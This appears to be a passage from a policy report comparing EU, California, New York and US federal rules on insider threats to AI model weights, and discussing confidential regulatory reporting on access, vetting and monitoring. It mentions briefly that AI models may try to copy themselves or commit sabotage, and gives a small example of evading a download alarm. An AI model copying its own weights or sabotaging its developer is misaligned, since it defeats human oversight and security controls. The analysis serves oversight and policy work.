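| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Yes, in recommending background checks on contractors who could reach the weights | The European AI Office | Under the EU's AI Act, up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
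| California's SB 53 | Only as part of "external parties" who might take the weights | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | In substance, as in California | The state attorney general and a new state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord | Not in the announced deadlines | Outside auditors hired by the companies | None of its own |

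The EU code is the most specific. Its security chapter requires companies to protect unreleased weights against insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves or commit sabotage. Companies must also describe their security measures to the AI Office. The code binds only companies that sign it, but other developers still have to show that they comply with the AI Act. Rules that name contractors solve only part of the problem, because background checks can miss a stolen identity.

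SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and risks from the company's internal use of its models, but Delaney and colleagues note that the law sets no minimum standard for the framework. A developer could therefore mention insiders briefly and promise little about them. Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what counts as a violation, so the law may even make a vague promise safer for the developer than a precise one.

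The penalties also differ greatly. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $16.3 billion, so a $1 million penalty would equal roughly 16 minutes of revenue. The European maximum, 3 percent of annual revenue, would be almost $1 billion if the second half matched the first. Only the European maximum seems large enough to change how such a company spends on security.

California's duty to report incidents also has a gap. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. If a contractor secretly sold a copy to a competitor, the developer might never have to report it.

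Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadlines implement the accord the companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after the December deadline, so the companies may hire auditors before anyone has decided whether they should examine contractors and cloud hosts. The auditors will also be non-employees with sensitive access, like the evaluators already working inside some developers.

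### Should developers report their defences in confidence?

In April 2026, Delaney and colleagues proposed a standard report on the risks of models that developers use internally. Evidence about malicious insiders would go in a confidential annex for regulators, while a separate public summary would cover the models' own misbehaviour.

The annex would cover three things:

- **Means**: how much more harm an insider could do with the internal model than with public ones.
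- **Motive**: how the company vets people for high-risk roles, how often employees and contractors break security rules, and how many people it has flagged as a concern.
- **Opportunity**: roughly how many employees and contractors can query the model, train it further, reach its weights or use a version with reduced safeguards.

Companies would update the report every three months, and within 14 days of a change that undermined their case for using the model safely.

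Delaney and colleagues want confidentiality because a public account of access rules, monitoring and vetting could show a malicious insider how to evade them. For example, a contractor who knew that an alarm sounded after 100 downloads could stop at 99. For the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of tests in which hired hackers attack their systems.

This is a good reason to hide alarm thresholds, but a weaker reason to hide the whole annex. If a developer disclosed that 40 contractors could use a model with reduced safeguards, an attacker would learn very little, while the public could see whether the number was rising. Anthropic has published plans to use fake model weights as traps without saying where it would put them. A regulator could publish approximate headcounts and keep the methods secret.

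The proposed headcounts cover "employees and contractors", and a cloud administrator may not be counted as either. A developer could report that no contractor can reach its weights even if dozens of people at its cloud host can. It would be better to count everyone who can reach each asset, whoever employs them, and to report cloud hosts' staff separately where the developer can only estimate their number.

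The value of reports in a confidential annex also depends on whether regulators can assess them, as Delaney and colleagues acknowledge. The regulator would have to protect the reports too, since a collection of several developers' weaknesses would attract the same spies the developers fear. The attackers who breached the US Office of Personnel Management used a contractor's credential, so a regulator that gave its own contractors access to the reports could recreate the contractor risk it was supposed to oversee.

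Regulators could reduce that danger by reading the most sensitive pages at the developer's offices and keeping only their conclusions. They would also need a way to warn other developers when one company's report revealed a problem at a shared supplier. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked trusted channels for sharing information about threats and incidents second in importance among the priorities they considered. Without such a channel, a regulator might know that an annotation vendor had a serious weakness while the vendor's other customers kept sending it their training instructions.
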